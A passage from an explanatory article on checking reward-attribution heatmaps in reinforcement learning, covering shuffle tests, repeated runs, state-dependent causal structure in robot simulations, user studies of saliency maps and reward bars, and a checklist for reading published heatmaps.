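We could adapt the label test to reward attribution by shuffling the rewards among the recorded steps, or the returns among the episodes, and retraining. Any pattern that remains must come from something other than the reward. The test would be useful for GRD's heatmap for Ant, where even with shuffled returns the contact-force cells might fade and the action cells might stay dark.

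Passing this kind of test is a minimum requirement. The wrong model in the running example would pass, because s2 predicts the reward until the rewards are shuffled.

Repeating the training from several random starts shows how much of a heatmap is due to chance. The researcher should also vary the settings, since a mask like GRD's can depend heavily on the sparsity penalty. For causal weights, it is just as important to compare the weights across different windows of data, because they can change with the agent's behaviour.

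Showing the runs separately is better than averaging them. If half the runs keep s1 and the other half keep s2, the average gives both a probability of 0.5. That looks like uncertainty about whether either variable matters, even though every run kept one of them. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the attribution is correct. If s1 is missing from the records, every run will keep s2, even if the reward depends on s1.

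### One mask for every state

A causal mask is fixed for the whole task, and methods with a sparsity penalty assume that most of its entries are zero. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on the dynamics of eight simulated tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a collection of robot environments. The simulator can calculate how much each state variable at the next step changes in response to a tiny change in each current state or action variable. If this slope is zero in every state, the causal graph has no arrow from the current variable to the later one.

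Slopes that were always zero were rare. Four of the eight tasks had none. In the other four, between 5% and 19% of the slopes between state variables were always zero. In CheetahRun, a task with a two-legged running robot, 17 of the 324 slopes were. No action variable had a slope that was always zero. These figures are upper limits because the researchers only examined states that trained agents visited, and a slope that was zero in all of those states might not be zero elsewhere.

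Zeros were much more common within particular states. In a task where a robot finger turns an object, many slopes were zero for about 85% of an episode. More variables influenced one another when the finger pushed the object than when it wasn't touching it. In another task, where a ball hangs from a cup by a string, the pattern of zeros changed when the string became taut. Patterns usually lasted for several steps before changing.

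A single fixed mask has to mark every influence that occurs at any time. In most of these tasks, a correct mask for the dynamics would therefore be almost entirely dark, and a reader would learn very little from it. A mask with many blank cells probably omits real influences that are weak or occasional. Separate masks for contact and no contact would be more informative.

The study concerns dynamics rather than rewards, and a reward function may use only two or three variables even if all the variables influence one another. But the result affects reward attribution in two ways. First, a reward that measures movement during a step, as in Ant, depends on whatever influences that movement. Second, an agent that keeps every variable that affects the reward through other variables, as in GRD's recursive definition, may have to keep nearly all the variables.

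Pandaram and colleagues also found that prediction accuracy is a poor guide to structure. They trained neural networks to predict the next state, and trained some of them to match the true slopes as well. Those networks had many more slopes near zero than the others, though still far fewer than the simulator, and predicted the next state about as accurately. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore produce quite different heatmaps.

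### What people learn from the pictures

A correct heatmap is of little use to a supervisor who misreads it. User studies test whether people understand a heatmap, but they can't show that it is correct, since people can also understand a wrong one.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 124 people with no background in AI watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars for the rewards the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Before each explanation, participants predicted which object the agent would attack. At the end, they described how it made its decisions.

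The group that saw both the bars and the saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Overall, people who saw the bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the evidence for the saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Only eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies, and all eight had seen the bars. That expectation was a real flaw in the agent's value estimates, left over from random attacks during training.

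No group consistently made the best predictions. In three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with no explanations did best. People who saw both explanations took longer than the separate delays from maps and bars would suggest, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. Some complained that there was too much information.

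In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments when the agent's choice matters most. Participants had to work out several agents' priorities, for example whether a driving agent gave more weight to speed or to changing lanes. After screening, the driving study had 127 participants and the Pacman study had 159. Half the groups saw reward bars, and half saw moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS while the others saw randomly chosen ones.

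The bars helped in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve results overall, though it may help with close decisions. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of answers were correct with both aids, 44% with bars and random moments, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone, and 18% with neither. These groups were small, so their uncertainty ranges overlap considerably.

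The task also favoured the bars, because they show almost exactly what participants had to find out. In Pacman, the researchers even determined the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which are the numbers in the bars. The agents also used Hybrid Reward Architecture, whose values can describe futures that the agent never pursues, so participants could read the bars correctly and still be misled about the agent.

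Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether 100 people could identify an agent's goal from saliency maps and other explanations of its behaviour. The researchers trained four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for surviving, and the fourth for losing a life quickly. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

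| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With 400 answers for each type, the last two results could be due to guessing. For each of the four goals, the most common answer people gave after seeing a saliency map was wrong. The forecast of expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which people could recognise because its rewards were negative.

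Participants' confidence matched their accuracy for the videos, but for the descriptions of the next action, more confident answers were less often correct. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) had already argued in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, because ratings only show their opinions.

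An earlier comparison, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), also gave saliency maps little support. Maps that highlighted whole objects were only as helpful as plain screenshots for predicting what a Pacman agent would do.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a more practical test. An AI coding agent would try to repair a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent with the help of one explanation method. One fault reduces the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, and another makes a temperature sensor read 5°C too high. The explanation method's score would be the repaired agent's performance compared with that of an agent repaired without any explanation method.

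This comparison matters because a capable coding agent might find many faults just by reading the code. The benchmark has no results yet, and a method that helps a coding agent may not help a person. Like the training results above, a successful repair wouldn't prove that every cell of a heatmap was right, but it would show that the explanation was good enough to act on.

### A checklist for reading a published heatmap

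1. Find out what the colour stands for, what a blank cell means, and whether the heatmap concerns a single reward, the return, a value estimate or the agent's choice.
2. Look for variables that the researchers didn't record. A dark cell may belong to a stand-in for one of them.
3. Look for near-copies among the recorded variables. They can share or exchange their attributions.
4. Check which cells have a known correct answer, and whether a simple rule such as "drop every variable that never changes" would get them right too.
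5. See whether anyone changed the variable itself and observed the reward, or only hid it from the model.
6. Compare runs with different random starts, penalties, thresholds and periods of training. If the paper shows only one heatmap, treat its details as provisional.
7. Ask whether one heatmap can describe every state, especially if the robot touches things only some of the time.
8. If the main evidence is that an agent learned better, look for a comparison with a shuffled heatmap.
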